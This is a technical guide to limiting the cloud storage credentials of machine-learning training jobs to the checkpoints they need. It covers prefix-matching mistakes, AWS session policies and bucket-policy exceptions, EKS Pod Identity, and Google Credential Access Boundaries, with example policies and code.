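# Limiting a training job's storage credential to the checkpoints it needs

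## Checkpoints in cloud storage and the credentials that jobs carry

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many checkpoints also hold optimizer state, the running quantities that the training algorithm needs to continue where it left off. Training a large model takes days or longer on many processors, any of which can fail, so the training program saves checkpoints at intervals and resumes from the latest one after a crash. A checkpoint of a large foundation model can be hundreds of gigabytes, according to the Amazon Web Services announcement *Amazon S3 Connector for PyTorch now supports Distributed Checkpoint* (2024).

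Files of that size often go to cloud storage, and the training job then needs a credential to read and write them. Anyone who obtains that credential has the same access as the job. If it covers every checkpoint a lab has, a log line that exposes it or a malicious software package inside one job puts all of them at risk. Limiting the credential to the files the job works with limits the damage to those files. But narrow credentials take work to set up and maintain, and labs commonly have a broad one that any job can use.

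### Many files under one name

A model too large for one processor is split across many, and each piece is saved to storage as its own file, called a shard. *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), the reference for the component of the widely used PyTorch framework that saves these files, specifies at least one file per rank (one of the cooperating training processes). A four-processor example in Lightning AI's *Distributed checkpoints (expert)* produces files named `__0_0.distcp` to `__3_0.distcp`, each about a quarter of the total size, plus a small `.metadata` file. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* gives a default of two files per rank, so a job with 512 ranks writes more than a thousand files each time it saves. Listing that many names in access rules before the files exist is impractical, so the rules have to match the prefix the names share.

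Suppose a lab keeps its checkpoints in a bucket (a named container of files, or "objects", in cloud storage) called `lab-checkpoints`. The lab has 200 active training runs, and each writes under `runs/RUN_ID/`. Shared starting models are stored under `base/`. Run r0417 is a fine-tuning run. It loads one existing model from `base/MODEL/`, trains it further, and saves the results under `runs/r0417/`. One of its shards might be `runs/r0417/step-8000/__0_0.distcp`.

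That only looks like a path through three folders. AWS's *Organizing objects in the Amazon S3 console by using folders* explains that ordinary buckets in S3, AWS's storage service, have a flat structure, and that the web console shows a folder wherever several names begin with the same string, called a prefix. AWS's *Organizing objects using prefixes* defines a prefix as a string of characters at the start of an object's name, of any length up to the name's 1,024-byte limit, and warns that "prefixes are not directories". The slash is a convention too. A program that lists `lab-checkpoints` and asks S3 to group names at the first slash gets back `base/` and `runs/`, but it could have grouped them by another character.

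### The closing slash

All this matters for access control because matching a prefix means comparing characters, one after another, with no regard to where a folder would end. Suppose the lab's early runs had three-digit numbers, and one of them, r041, is still in the bucket:

```
runs/r041/step-0500/__0_0.distcp
runs/r0410/step-2000/__0_0.distcp
runs/r0417/step-8000/__0_0.distcp
```

All three names begin with `runs/r041`, but only the first begins with `runs/r041/`. A rule meant for run r041 that lacks the trailing slash therefore also covers r0417 and every other run from r0410 to r0419.

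It is easy to leave out the trailing slash, because it rarely changes anything on an ordinary file system. *S3 prefixes are not directories*, by the developer alexwlchan, describes this mistake in a storage service with numbered versions. Listing `v1` without the slash also returned the files of `v10` and `v11`, which is how S3 is specified to behave.

Access rules on AWS work the same way. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, an asterisk in a rule's resource path matches any characters, including slashes. `runs/r041*` is therefore too wide, because it also matches run `r0417`. The right path is `runs/r041/*`, which covers every shard of every checkpoint of run `r041`, however deep the names go. The sample policy in AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon S3* that gives each user a private prefix has the necessary closing slash in both the object path and the condition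 on listing. Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* is less consistent. One of its sample conditions matches names that start with `customer-a`, which would also admit a customer called `customer-ab`, while another ends safely in `customer-a/invoices/`.

Giving every run a four-digit number would remove the clash between r041 and r0417, but r0417 would still clash with names people add later, such as `r0417-old` or `r0417-eval`.

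Software vendors have made the same error inside their own products, where customers may be unable to see it. SeaweedFS, a distributed storage system, had it twice. Until version 4.24, a token for `/tenant1` also allowed reading and writing in `/tenant1234`, `/tenant1-old` and `/tenant1backup`, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-72921 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's public catalogue of software flaws. A separate check in the system's file-transfer server had the same fault until version 4.40. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-77317* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that a user with access to `/tenants/alice` could also read the files under `/tenants/alice2`, and overwrite them if the permission included writing. MinIO's *Security Advisory* describes a 2019 version of the mistake in which a user with access to one bucket could get into any bucket whose name began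 with the same characters. An asterisk in a run or table name can cause a related problem. In Apache Polaris' *CVE-2026-42810*, such a name widened a credential for one data table to other tables. Prefix rules are sound if whoever writes them, or writes the code that checks them, ends the prefix at a slash and controls which characters a name may contain.

### One request, from job to storage

When run r0417 starts, it needs the first shard of its base model. On AWS, the job takes on a role, an identity with attached permissions that a job can assume for a limited time. (The nearest counterpart on Google Cloud is a service account, an identity for software rather than for a person.) AWS's token service then issues the job a temporary credential consisting of an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. The job uses these to sign a request to S3 to read `base/MODEL/__0_0.distcp`.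 AWS uses the signature to identify the principal, meaning the user, role or service account that made the request, and collects the policies that apply to it. A policy lists actions and the resources on which a principal may or may not perform them. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, IAM (the company's identity and access system) refuses requests by default, but an explicit permission overrides that default, and an explicit prohibition overrides any permission. S3 therefore returns the shard if a policy allows the job to read it and no policy forbids it. A request from the same job for a file under `runs/r0388/` fails unless somebody has written a policy that allows it.

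A temporary credential lasts from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. Until it expires, anyone who holds it can use it. On a rented AWS machine with a role attached, every application can get the credential, so a compromised software library has the same access as the training program.

A thief can copy many checkpoints before a credential expires. At 10 gigabits per second, a 300-gigabyte checkpoint takes four minutes to copy, so a thief with a one-hour credential could take fifteen, and more by copying from several machines in parallel. An intruder who stays inside the job can also keep requesting new credentials, because a job that runs for days has to be able to renew its own.

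### What run r0417 does to the bucket

The run's dealings with storage are few. The permission names below are those in AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations*.

| What the run does | Names involved | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reads its starting model | `base/MODEL/` | `s3:GetObject` |
| Lists its own checkpoints to find the latest | `runs/r0417/` | `s3:ListBucket` |
| Writes a new checkpoint | `runs/r0417/` | `s3:PutObject`, and `s3:AbortMultipartUpload` to abandon an upload in parts |
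| Resumes from the latest checkpoint | `runs/r0417/` | `s3:GetObject` |
| Deletes old checkpoints | `runs/r0417/` | `s3:DeleteObject` |

Reading and writing are operations on an object, so a policy can name the objects, but listing is an operation on the bucket, so the policy has to name the whole bucket and add a condition on the prefix that the job requests. Without that condition, r0417 could list the names of all the objects in `lab-checkpoints`, though not read their contents. Google Cloud warns that in its storage, too, a condition on object names alone works for reading but fails for listing.

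If the lab encrypts its checkpoints with its own key in AWS Key Management Service (KMS), the job also needs `kms:Decrypt` to read them and `kms:GenerateDataKey` to write them. Completing a multipart upload requires `kms:Decrypt` as well. Because these permissions apply to the key, using one key for the whole bucket does not by itself separate one run from another.

A credential's reach is the set of objects it can list, read, write or delete, and it can differ for each operation. For example, run r0417 has to read from two places but write to only one.

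A credential that can read more checkpoints than its job needs threatens the secrecy of other runs' models. Someone who uses it to copy another run's shards has that run's model, and the copying doesn't interrupt the run or leave any sign, except perhaps in the access logs.

A job that can write or delete more than it needs to threatens the integrity of other runs. If it can delete under `runs/r0388/`, it can destroy days of work. Withholding the delete permission does not prevent this, because writing an object under an existing name replaces it, unless the bucket keeps old versions. More subtly, an attacker could swap in altered weights, which r0388 would load the next time it resumed. PyTorch loads everything in a checkpoint that is not an array of numbers through `torch.load()`, which reads Python's pickle format. A pickle file can contain instructions that run on the machine that opens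 it, unless the loader restricts what it accepts. Write access to another run's checkpoints may therefore let an attacker run code on that run's machines. Write access under `base/` would be worse, since every run that starts from a model stored there would load the altered version.

Delete permission is the easiest to remove from a job's credential, because a lifecycle rule on the bucket can delete objects after a set age instead.

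### A shared role and a narrow credential

In the broad arrangement, all 200 runs use one role, whose policy allows reading anywhere in `lab-checkpoints`. Broad policies like this are easy to find. *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, AWS's guide to permissions for its managed training service, first gives a sample policy for training jobs that allows reading, writing and listing on every resource, and then a tighter version. The arrangement is convenient because the lab writes the policy once, a new run needs no preparation, and a researcher can compare two runs or restart from a colleague's checkpoint without extra setup.

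The role usually needs broad write access too. Each of the 200 jobs must save its own checkpoints through the same identity, and a fixed list of paths gives every job the same access, so the policy has to allow writes anywhere under `runs/`. The lab can still make `base/` read-only and has little reason not to.

In the narrow arrangement, run r0417 carries a credential that can read `base/MODEL/` and `runs/r0417/` but can write, delete and list only under `runs/r0417/`. The credential for each run may come from the cloud provider's tools for narrowing a role, a separate identity for each run, or a broker, which is a service that issues short-lived credentials on request. AWS's *Managing access with S3 Access Grants* points out that the customer has to build the broker's decision logic.

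If r0417's credential leaks, the shared role exposes 200 runs and every base model, while the narrow credential exposes only one run and one base model. The figure of 200 is a minimum, because the shared role also reaches the checkpoints of finished runs, which stay in the bucket until somebody removes them.

The base model may well be the most valuable thing in the bucket, and r0417 has to read it however narrow its credential is. If all 200 runs start from the same base model, any one of their 200 narrow credentials is enough to steal it. Narrowing the credentials therefore protects that model's integrity but does almost nothing to keep it secret. It does help keep other runs' checkpoints and unused base models secret from r0417, though the value of this depends on how much they differ from what r0417 already has.

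Several kinds of evidence bear on whether narrowing a job's credential is worth the work. The providers' published access rules establish what limits a credential can carry, since the storage services enforce them, but they don't show whether anyone uses the narrow forms. Services that issue narrow credentials are evidence that the approach is practical, and their security advisories record how it goes wrong. Default policies indicate what access a job gets when nobody intervenes, and surveys can indicate how often that happens. Security researchers and intruders have found out what particular broad credentials gave access to. Their findings are the most direct evidence of harm but a poor guide to its frequency, because only the cases that somebody noticed and published can be counted. Published limits on roles, policies and request rates can be used to calculate what 200 runs would require,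 apart from the engineers' time.

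## How AWS session policies narrow a role's credential

A lab on AWS can use one role for all 200 runs and still give each run different permissions. The program that requests a temporary credential for the role can attach a session policy, which limits what that credential can do. The session policy uses the same format as other AWS policies and doesn't change the role itself.

Suppose the lab's shared role is called `checkpoint-jobs`. Its own policy allows reading and listing everything in `lab-checkpoints`, writing and deleting anywhere under `runs/`, and using the lab's encryption key.

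### Requesting a capped credential

The program that launches run r0417 has a credential of its own. It uses this to send a request called AssumeRole to AWS's Security Token Service (STS). In Python, with the parameters that AWS's *assume_role* lists, the request looks like this:

```python
response = sts.assume_role(
    RoleArn="arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/checkpoint-jobs",
    RoleSessionName="r0417",
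    Policy=policy_for_r0417,
    DurationSeconds=3600,
)
```

`RoleArn` is the role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), AWS's format for the full name of anything in an account. The account number here is made up. `RoleSessionName` is a label of 2 to 64 characters that the launcher chooses. `Policy` is the text of the session policy.

STS checks whether the launcher may assume the role. Every role has a trust policy that lists who can assume it, separate from the policy that lists what the role can do. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, a launcher in the same account may assume the role if the trust policy lists the launcher, or if it lists the account and the launcher's own policy allows the call. STS also rejects a session policy that is malformed or too large.

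If the request succeeds, STS returns a temporary credential, which the launcher passes to the job. AWS's *How do I resolve the "PackedPolicyTooLarge" error* explains that STS stores the session policy inside the credential's session token. The policy therefore still limits a thief who copies the credential. The thief can't avoid it by leaving out the token, because AWS doesn't accept temporary keys without one.

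A session can last from 15 minutes up to a maximum that the lab sets on the role, between 1 and 12 hours. The default is one hour. If the launcher is running under an assumed role, the limit is one hour regardless of the role's setting. A ten-day training run therefore needs at least 20 credentials in sequence, or 240 if each lasts an hour, and the launcher has to attach the session policy every time. If it omits the policy from one renewal, the job has all of the role's permissions until that credential expires.

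The `Policy` parameter is optional, so the launcher can request a credential without a session policy. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* specifies that AWS ignores the caller's policies when it decides what the session may do, so even a launcher with no storage permissions can obtain a credential that reads every checkpoint. If the job can assume `checkpoint-jobs`, it can request another credential with no policy, so the job must not have permission to assume the role.

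The capped credential normally can't be used to get another temporary credential. The policy for r0417 below doesn't list `sts:AssumeRole`, so AWS refuses that call unless the role's trust policy grants it in one of the unusual forms described under bucket policies. AWS also refuses calls to GetSessionToken and GetFederationToken, which issue temporary credentials too, if they are made with a credential that came from AssumeRole.

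### The intersection rule

A session may make only the requests that both the role's policies and the session policy allow.

In an AWS example, a role's policy allows listing a bucket called `productionapp` and reading, writing and deleting its objects. The session policy allows all of these except deletion, so the resulting credential can't delete objects.

Suppose the job for r0417 tries to read a shard under `runs/r0388/`. AWS first checks every applicable policy for an explicit prohibition and finds none. It then finds that the role's policy allows the read but the session policy has no statement allowing it, so it refuses the request. If the launcher had passed no session policy, AWS would have created a default one that allows everything, according to AWS's (2025) description of its enforcement code.

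A session policy can't add permissions, because the result is an intersection. If a launcher passes a policy that allows every action on every resource by mistake, R ∩ S is just R. The job gets all of the role's permissions, but it still can't write under `base/`, because the role can't. So it is worth keeping the role's own policy as tight as the 200 runs allow, even when every run has a session policy.

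### The policy for r0417

This session policy lets r0417 do what it needs to do to the bucket, and nothing else:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/base/MODEL/*",
        "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/runs/r0417/*"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
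      "Action": [
        "s3:PutObject",
        "s3:AbortMultipartUpload",
        "s3:DeleteObject"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/runs/r0417/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "runs/r0417/*" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
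      "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:GenerateDataKey"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:kms:us-east-1:111122223333:key/1234abcd-12ab-34cd-56ef-1234567890ab"
    }
  ]
}
```

The statement for `s3:GetObject` covers reading. It names two paths, the base model and the run's own checkpoints, each with the closing slash.

Writing and deleting are in a separate statement because r0417 may do them in only one place. If the lab merged the two statements to save space, r0417's session policy would permit writing to the base model, leaving only the role's policy to prevent it.

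The listing statement names the whole bucket and puts the prefix in a condition, because `s3:ListBucket` accepts only the bucket's ARN, according to an answer on AWS's question-and-answer site, *what is custom identity provider policy format*. A statement that allowed the action on `lab-checkpoints/runs/r0417/*` would match nothing. With `StringLike` and a closing asterisk in the condition, the job can list `runs/r0417/` or anything deeper, such as `runs/r0417/step-8000/`. AWS refuses a request for `runs/r0417`, without the trailing slash.

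The last statement is needed only if the lab encrypts its checkpoints with its own KMS key. The intersection rule applies to keys as well as files, so the session policy must include the role's permission to use the key. The key's own policy must also allow the access. If the base models are encrypted with a separate key, r0417 also needs `kms:Decrypt` on that key, but not `kms:GenerateDataKey`.

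Leaving out any one part has a different effect, and some of the effects take a long time to appear:

| Missing part | What happens to r0417 |
|---|---|
| Read access to `base/MODEL/` | It can't load its starting model, and fails at launch |
| Read access to `runs/r0417/` | It saves checkpoints but can't resume from them |
| `s3:PutObject` | It trains normally until the first save, which fails |
| `s3:AbortMultipartUpload` | Pieces of abandoned uploads stay in storage |
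| `s3:DeleteObject` | Old checkpoints accumulate, unless a lifecycle rule removes them |
| The whole listing statement | It can't look up its latest checkpoint |
| Only the condition on listing | Everything works, and it can list every name in the bucket |
| `kms:Decrypt` | It can't read encrypted files or complete an upload in parts |
| `kms:GenerateDataKey` | It can read encrypted files but can't write them |

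A policy that lets a run save checkpoints but not resume from them is probably the most damaging of these mistakes, because nobody notices it until a machine fails, perhaps a week into training. A short trial run that is stopped and resumed under the same policy would reveal the problem. This test would not catch the missing condition on listing, because an overly broad policy causes no errors.

The session policy also blocks everything else the role could do. If r0417 uses the same credential to read training data from another bucket or send logs to an AWS service, the policy needs a statement for each.

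A session policy can also limit a job to part of a run. For an evaluation job that needs one checkpoint of r0417, the policy can allow only `s3:GetObject` on `lab-checkpoints/runs/r0417/step-8000/*`, plus the decryption permission if the files are encrypted. The job has no write permission, so a fault in the evaluation code can't damage the run.

### Bucket policies that bypass the cap

Permissions can come from a bucket's own policy as well as the role's. The bucket policy names the principals that may use the bucket, and how it names them determines whether the session policy limits the permissions it grants. Names that differ by only a few characters can have different effects.

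The session policy limits any permissions that the bucket policy grants to the role, because AWS adds them to the role's own permissions before applying the session policy. Permissions granted to the session's ARN are added afterwards, so the session policy doesn't limit them. For r0417, that ARN is `arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/checkpoint-jobs/r0417`, which ends with the role's name and the label that the launcher chose.

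Another exception is easier to trigger by accident. AWS specifies that session policies do not limit permissions granted by a bucket policy that names every principal with an asterisk and then uses an `aws:PrincipalArn` condition to require that the requester's role be `checkpoint-jobs`. An engineer could well have used this pattern, because it appears to mean the same as naming the role directly and AWS mentions it as an alternative.

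Write B₁ for what the bucket policy grants to the role by name, B₂ for what it grants to the session by name or through the asterisk and condition, and D for everything that any policy explicitly prohibits. Within one AWS account, the session may then do:

((R ∪ B₁) ∩ S) ∪ B₂, minus D

Only B₂ escapes S. For r0417, suppose the bucket policy allows reading everything in `lab-checkpoints`, and consider whether the job can read a shard of r0388:

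| Whom the bucket policy names | Can r0417 read r0388's shard? |
|---|---|
| The account | No. This trusts the account, and the session still needs permission from elsewhere |
| The role `checkpoint-jobs` | No. The session policy caps it |
| The session `checkpoint-jobs/r0417` | Yes |
| Anyone (`*`), if `aws:PrincipalArn` is the role | Yes, and so can each of the other 199 runs |

Another weakness of naming a session is that the caller of AssumeRole chooses the label at the end of the ARN, so the permission goes to any of the role's sessions labeled `r0417`. The lab can restrict which labels a caller may use with a condition in the role's trust policy, but it has to know to add one.

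The exceptions concern permissions that the session policy merely fails to mention. An explicit prohibition still overrides them, and AWS looks for prohibitions in session policies too. A lab that doesn't control the bucket policy, or doesn't trust it to stay as it is, can therefore add a prohibition to r0417's session policy:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject*",
  "NotResource": [
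    "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/base/MODEL/*",
    "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/runs/r0417/*"
  ]
}
```

`NotResource` applies the statement to everything except the paths in the list. The statement prevents r0417 from reading another run's shards, whatever the bucket policy grants. Writes and deletions would need a similar statement that lists only the run's own path.

### Testing a real job

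AWS's documentation is very good evidence of the rule, since AWS wrote the enforcement code and customers depend on it. But it can't show whether a particular lab's jobs have capped credentials. That depends on whether the launcher passes a policy at every renewal, whether the job has another way to obtain the role, and what the bucket policy contains. A mistake in any of these would not disrupt training.

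A lab can test a session policy by attempting requests it should block. Using r0417's credential, a test program tries to read a known object under `runs/r0388/` and then to list `runs/`. AWS should refuse both. AWS's Kubernetes walkthrough, *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity*, uses the same approach. It creates a role that can list and create buckets, adds a session policy that allows only listing, and then tries both. Listing succeeds, and creating a bucket returns "Access Denied".

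The test takes only a couple of requests, so a launcher could run it every time it issues a credential. An auditor can also search CloudTrail, AWS's log of calls made in an account, for AssumeRole requests that started `checkpoint-jobs` sessions without a session policy.

### How many prefixes fit

The text of a session policy, together with the ARNs of any stored policies passed with it, can't exceed 2,048 characters. AWS lists this as a limit that customers can't increase.

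The policy for r0417 has 859 characters as printed above, and 623 without spaces and line breaks. AWS says it ignores white space when it measures the policies attached to a role, but does not say the same about session policies, so removing it is sensible.

That leaves 1,425 characters. Each additional run that r0417 may read takes 44 characters, for a path such as `"arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/runs/r0388/*"` and the comma before it, so the policy has room for 32 more, or 34 readable prefixes in total. If r0417 also needed to write, delete and list in each additional run, each would take 103 characters, and the policy could cover 14 runs including its own. Real model names are longer than `MODEL`, and the prohibition in the previous section takes 147 characters, so the practical limits are a little lower.

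This is enough space for an ordinary training run, but not for a job that compares all 200 runs, which would need about 8,800 characters of paths. The policy could allow `runs/*` instead, but that would not narrow the job's read access. The lab could still deny the job write and delete access, which would protect the integrity of the runs but not their secrecy.

AWS also accepts up to 10 managed policies, which are stored in the account under their own names. The caller passes only their ARNs. Each managed policy can have 6,144 characters, not counting white space. That is enough for 137 readable prefixes in the example, so two policies would cover all 200 runs. Only one of the session policies has to allow a request, along with the role's own policy. Someone has to create the managed policies before the call and update them whenever the set of runs changes, so they suit a few recurring kinds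 of job better than runs that each need a different policy.

AWS sets a separate limit on the compressed form. STS packs the session policy, the ARNs of managed policies and any session tags (names and values attached to the credential) into the session token, and a request can fail because the packed result is too large even if the text is under 2,048 characters. Utoolity's *Prevent Federation Error due to PackedPolicyTooLargeException* relays an answer from the AWS team, which says that AWS doesn't specify how it calculates the packed size and acknowledges that customers may find it hard to determine before making the call.

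One HashiCorp customer exceeded the space limit while using Vault, HashiCorp's software for issuing credentials, with a long list of policies in the configuration. HashiCorp's *When generating AWS secrets in Vault the following error was returned* reports that the request used 119% of the allotted space.

STS reports the percentage of the limit used in each successful response, so a lab can measure its longest policy in advance. AWS has deprecated the `PackedPolicySize` field for this figure in favour of `SessionTokenUtilization`, though its older pages still describe `PackedPolicySize`.

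To make a policy smaller, AWS suggests removing the optional `Sid` labels and passing managed policies by name, both of which are harmless. AWS also recommends shortening actions and paths with wildcards "where appropriate", which a lab should do carefully. Replacing a list of runs with `runs/r04*` saves a lot of space, but it allows access to every run whose ID begins with r04. A launcher that builds policies automatically should fail when a policy is too long, instead of shortening it with wildcards.

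### Session policies on Kubernetes

Many labs schedule training with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across a group of machines. Amazon EKS is AWS's managed version, and its Pod Identity feature makes the AssumeRole call for the job. An administrator associates a Kubernetes service account with an AWS role. Any pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together) that runs under that service account then receives credentials for the role.

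In March 2026 AWS added session policies to this feature. AWS's *PodIdentityAssociation* specifies the policy as a field of the stored association, so it applies at every renewal without any action from the launcher. It has the same limit of 2,048 characters. When an administrator saves a policy, EKS validates it with a trial call to STS, which catches errors before a job depends on it.

The job doesn't choose its own session policy. According to AWS (2025), a service within EKS assumes the role, and an agent on each machine passes the credentials to the pods there. The job's code needs no changes. The job also doesn't need permission to assume `checkpoint-jobs`, so it can be denied the easiest way around a session policy, which is to assume the role directly without one.

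But all pods under one service account share one policy. If the lab's 200 runs use a single service account, that policy has to allow the access that every run needs. To give r0417 its own policy, the lab has to create a service account for r0417, associate it with `checkpoint-jobs`, store the policy above in the association, and delete the service account and association when the run ends. EKS allows 5,000 associations per cluster, so 200 is well within the limit. The lab also has to control who can start pods, because Kubernetes normally lets anyone who can create pods in a namespace (a named division of the cluster) run them under any service account there.

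Using a session policy on EKS rules out separating runs by session tags. By default, EKS attaches six session tags to each credential: the cluster's name and ARN, the namespace, the service account, and the pod's name and unique ID. A policy on the role can check these tags against a resource, so each run doesn't need its own policy. But an administrator who stores a session policy must turn the tags off, or EKS rejects the association because the packed policy would be too large. Any existing rule that depends on the tags then stops matching, such as AWS's example of a rule that lets a pod read only objects tagged with its own cluster's name.

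EKS imposes this restriction. A launcher that calls AssumeRole directly can pass a session policy with up to 50 session tags, if their combined packed size is within the AWS limit.

AWS warns that pods continue to receive credentials with the old permissions for up to 10 seconds after an administrator tightens a policy. A running job can keep the old permissions for longer, because its pod uses a cached credential until that credential expires. Because the session policy is inside the token, a stolen credential also keeps its old permissions until it expires, so changing the stored policy is a poor way to respond to a leak.

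New associations can also take several seconds to take effect. AWS's *CreatePodIdentityAssociation* recommends creating them in a separate setup step, outside an application's critical paths. A lab that creates one for each run should do so before it schedules the pods, and check that the credential works before it starts hundreds of expensive processors.

Some labs keep checkpoints in a different AWS account from the one that runs the cluster. In that case, EKS can assume a role in the cluster's account and use it to assume a target role in the storage account. The session policy applies only to the target role, whose credentials the pod receives, so it still limits r0417's access.

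The machine that runs the pod also has a role, and its metadata service, an internal address, gives out credentials. AWS warns that unless the administrator blocks pods from this service, a container can obtain the machine's role and may be able to get the credentials of other pods on the same machine. Pods that use the machine's own network connection, as some distributed training jobs do for speed, always have access to the service. If the machine's role can read `lab-checkpoints`, r0417 can too, regardless of the session policy on its own credential.

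## How Google access boundaries and Azure shared access signatures narrow a token

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure can also give r0417 less access than the identity behind it has. On AWS, the launcher sets the limit when it requests a credential. On Google Cloud, a program gets an ordinary access token for a service account, then exchanges it for a second token with narrower permissions. On Azure, the program gets a signing key and uses it to sign its own tokens, each limited to one path.

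Suppose the lab keeps `lab-checkpoints` on Google Cloud, and all 200 runs share one service account with the same access to the bucket as the AWS role `checkpoint-jobs`.

### The fields of a Credential Access Boundary

A Credential Access Boundary is a list of rules, written in JSON, that caps what the exchanged token may do. Google Cloud gives each rule three fields:

- `availableResource` is the full name of one bucket. It can't be an object or a prefix.
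- `availablePermissions` is the most that the token may do in that bucket. It lists roles, which on Google Cloud are named sets of permissions and not identities as on AWS. If no predefined role has the right permissions, the lab has to create a custom one.
- `availabilityCondition` is optional and narrows the rule to some of the bucket's objects. It contains an expression that is true or false for each request. Without it, the rule covers the whole bucket.

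As with an AWS session policy, the token can do only what both the boundary and the service account's own roles allow. This is a first attempt at a boundary for r0417:

```json
{
  "accessBoundary": {
    "accessBoundaryRules": [
      {
        "availableResource": "//storage.googleapis.com/projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints",
        "availablePermissions": ["inRole:roles/storage.objectViewer"],
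        "availabilityCondition": {
          "expression": "resource.name.startsWith('projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints/objects/base/MODEL/')"
        }
      },
      {
        "availableResource": "//storage.googleapis.com/projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints",
        "availablePermissions": ["inRole:roles/storage.objectUser"],
        "availabilityCondition": {
          "expression": "resource.name.startsWith('projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints/objects/runs/r0417/')"
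        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The rule for the base model uses the Storage Object Viewer role, which doesn't allow writing. The rule for the run's own checkpoints uses Storage Object User, which allows reading, listing, writing and deleting. Both conditions end in a slash, for the same reason as on AWS.

Replacing an object on Google Cloud requires permission to delete it. If the lab used the Object Viewer and Object Creator roles for `runs/r0417/` instead, the run could add checkpoints but couldn't damage existing ones. This is safer, but it can break a restart. If r0417 crashes halfway through saving step 8000 and resumes from step 7000, it can't overwrite the shards it saved before the crash when it reaches step 8000 again.

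### The listing error

With this boundary, r0417 can load its base model and save checkpoints, but it can't list them to find the latest. Google Cloud documents the mistake. The condition compares `resource.name` with a prefix, and the value of `resource.name` depends on the kind of request:

| Request | Value of `resource.name` | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read a shard | `projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints/objects/runs/r0417/step-8000/__0_0.distcp` | True |
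| List `runs/r0417/` | `projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints` | False |

For a listing request, `resource.name` ends with the bucket's name, so it can't begin with the longer string in the condition. Adding another role wouldn't help, because Storage Object User already includes permission to list objects.

The solution is to check a separate attribute, `objectListPrefix`, which holds the prefix that the job asked to list. The condition for the run's own checkpoints becomes:

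```
resource.name.startsWith('projects/_/buckets/lab-checkpoints/objects/runs/r0417/') ||
api.getAttribute('storage.googleapis.com/objectListPrefix', '').startsWith('runs/r0417/')
```

The two bars mean "or". The `resource.name` line allows reads, writes and deletions, and the `objectListPrefix` line allows listing. If a list request has no prefix, the attribute defaults to an empty string, so r0417 can't list the whole bucket. The base model's rule needs the same addition only if the training code lists `base/MODEL/` before loading the model.

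Deleting the condition would also make listing work, but the token would then let its holder write to and delete any of the other 199 runs.

### What a boundary can't cover

A token can have only one boundary, with at most 10 rules. According to Google Cloud's *Options*, the boundary should also not exceed 2,048 characters. The corrected boundary for r0417 takes 673 characters without the spaces and line breaks between fields. That leaves room to make about five more runs readable if each has its own rule, or about 15 if they share one condition. A lab is therefore likely to reach the character limit before the rule limit.

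Access boundaries work only with Cloud Storage. A token with a boundary can't access anything outside that boundary, so if r0417 also sends logs to another Google service, it needs a separate credential. For other services, Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* suggests using several service accounts with different roles. Boundaries also apply only to OAuth 2.0 access tokens, the ordinary short-lived tokens that Google's libraries use.

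### Server-side and client-side exchange

A broker usually performs the exchange, so that the job never has the broad token. It can do this in two ways.

In the server-side exchange, the broker sends the broad token and the boundary to Google's Security Token Service, which returns a narrow token. The broker must call the service again for each new token.

In the client-side exchange, the broker obtains cryptographic material from the same service and generates narrow tokens itself for a set period, such as an hour. It can use a different boundary for each token. Google Cloud recommends this method because it is faster and suits programs that need many different tokens.

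The broker should be the "client" here, not the training job. A job that held the material could produce a token for any run, and so give itself all of the service account's storage access.

Google's libraries support the client-side exchange only in Java. They support the server-side exchange in Go, Java, Node.js and Python, where it requires `google-auth` 2.0.0 or later. A lab that writes its broker in Python therefore has to use the server-side exchange or implement the client-side exchange itself.

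This is a small loss for training. If each of the 200 runs needs one token an hour, the broker makes 200 calls an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Google Cloud's *Class ClientSideCredentialAccessBoundaryFactory (1.42.1)* recommends the server-side exchange when the rules seldom change or a program reuses one token many times, and both are true of r0417. The number of calls would matter more if every process in a 512-rank job requested its own token, but the processes can share one.

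The training code doesn't perform either exchange. It needs only a way to get a new token before the old one expires, and Google's Python library accepts a function for this:

```python
from google.cloud import storage
from google.oauth2 import credentials

def refresh_handler(request, scopes=None):
    return token_from_broker()   # the token and its expiry time

creds = credentials.Credentials(None, refresh_handler=refresh_handler)
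client = storage.Client(credentials=creds)
```

The lab has to write `token_from_broker`, which contacts its broker. If the training code reaches storage through another library, that library has to accept these credentials too. Otherwise it may use the machine's default credentials, which could allow broader access.

Google Cloud publishes a longer Python sample that would be unsafe to copy unchanged. Its refresh function creates the narrow token inside the program that uses it, so that program also has the broad credential. According to comments in the code, this is only for illustration. The sample also uses the first three characters of the object's name as the prefix. For a shard of r0417, those are `run`, so the token could read every run in the bucket. The sample inserts the prefix into the condition as plain text, so an apostrophe in a run name could change the condition's meaning,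 which is another reason to control the characters in run names.

### Stopping a leaked Google token

A service account's token lasts up to an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the lab has extended the limit. Google Cloud can't revoke the token before it expires, but the lab can block it by disabling or deleting the service account, or by applying a policy that denies the account access.

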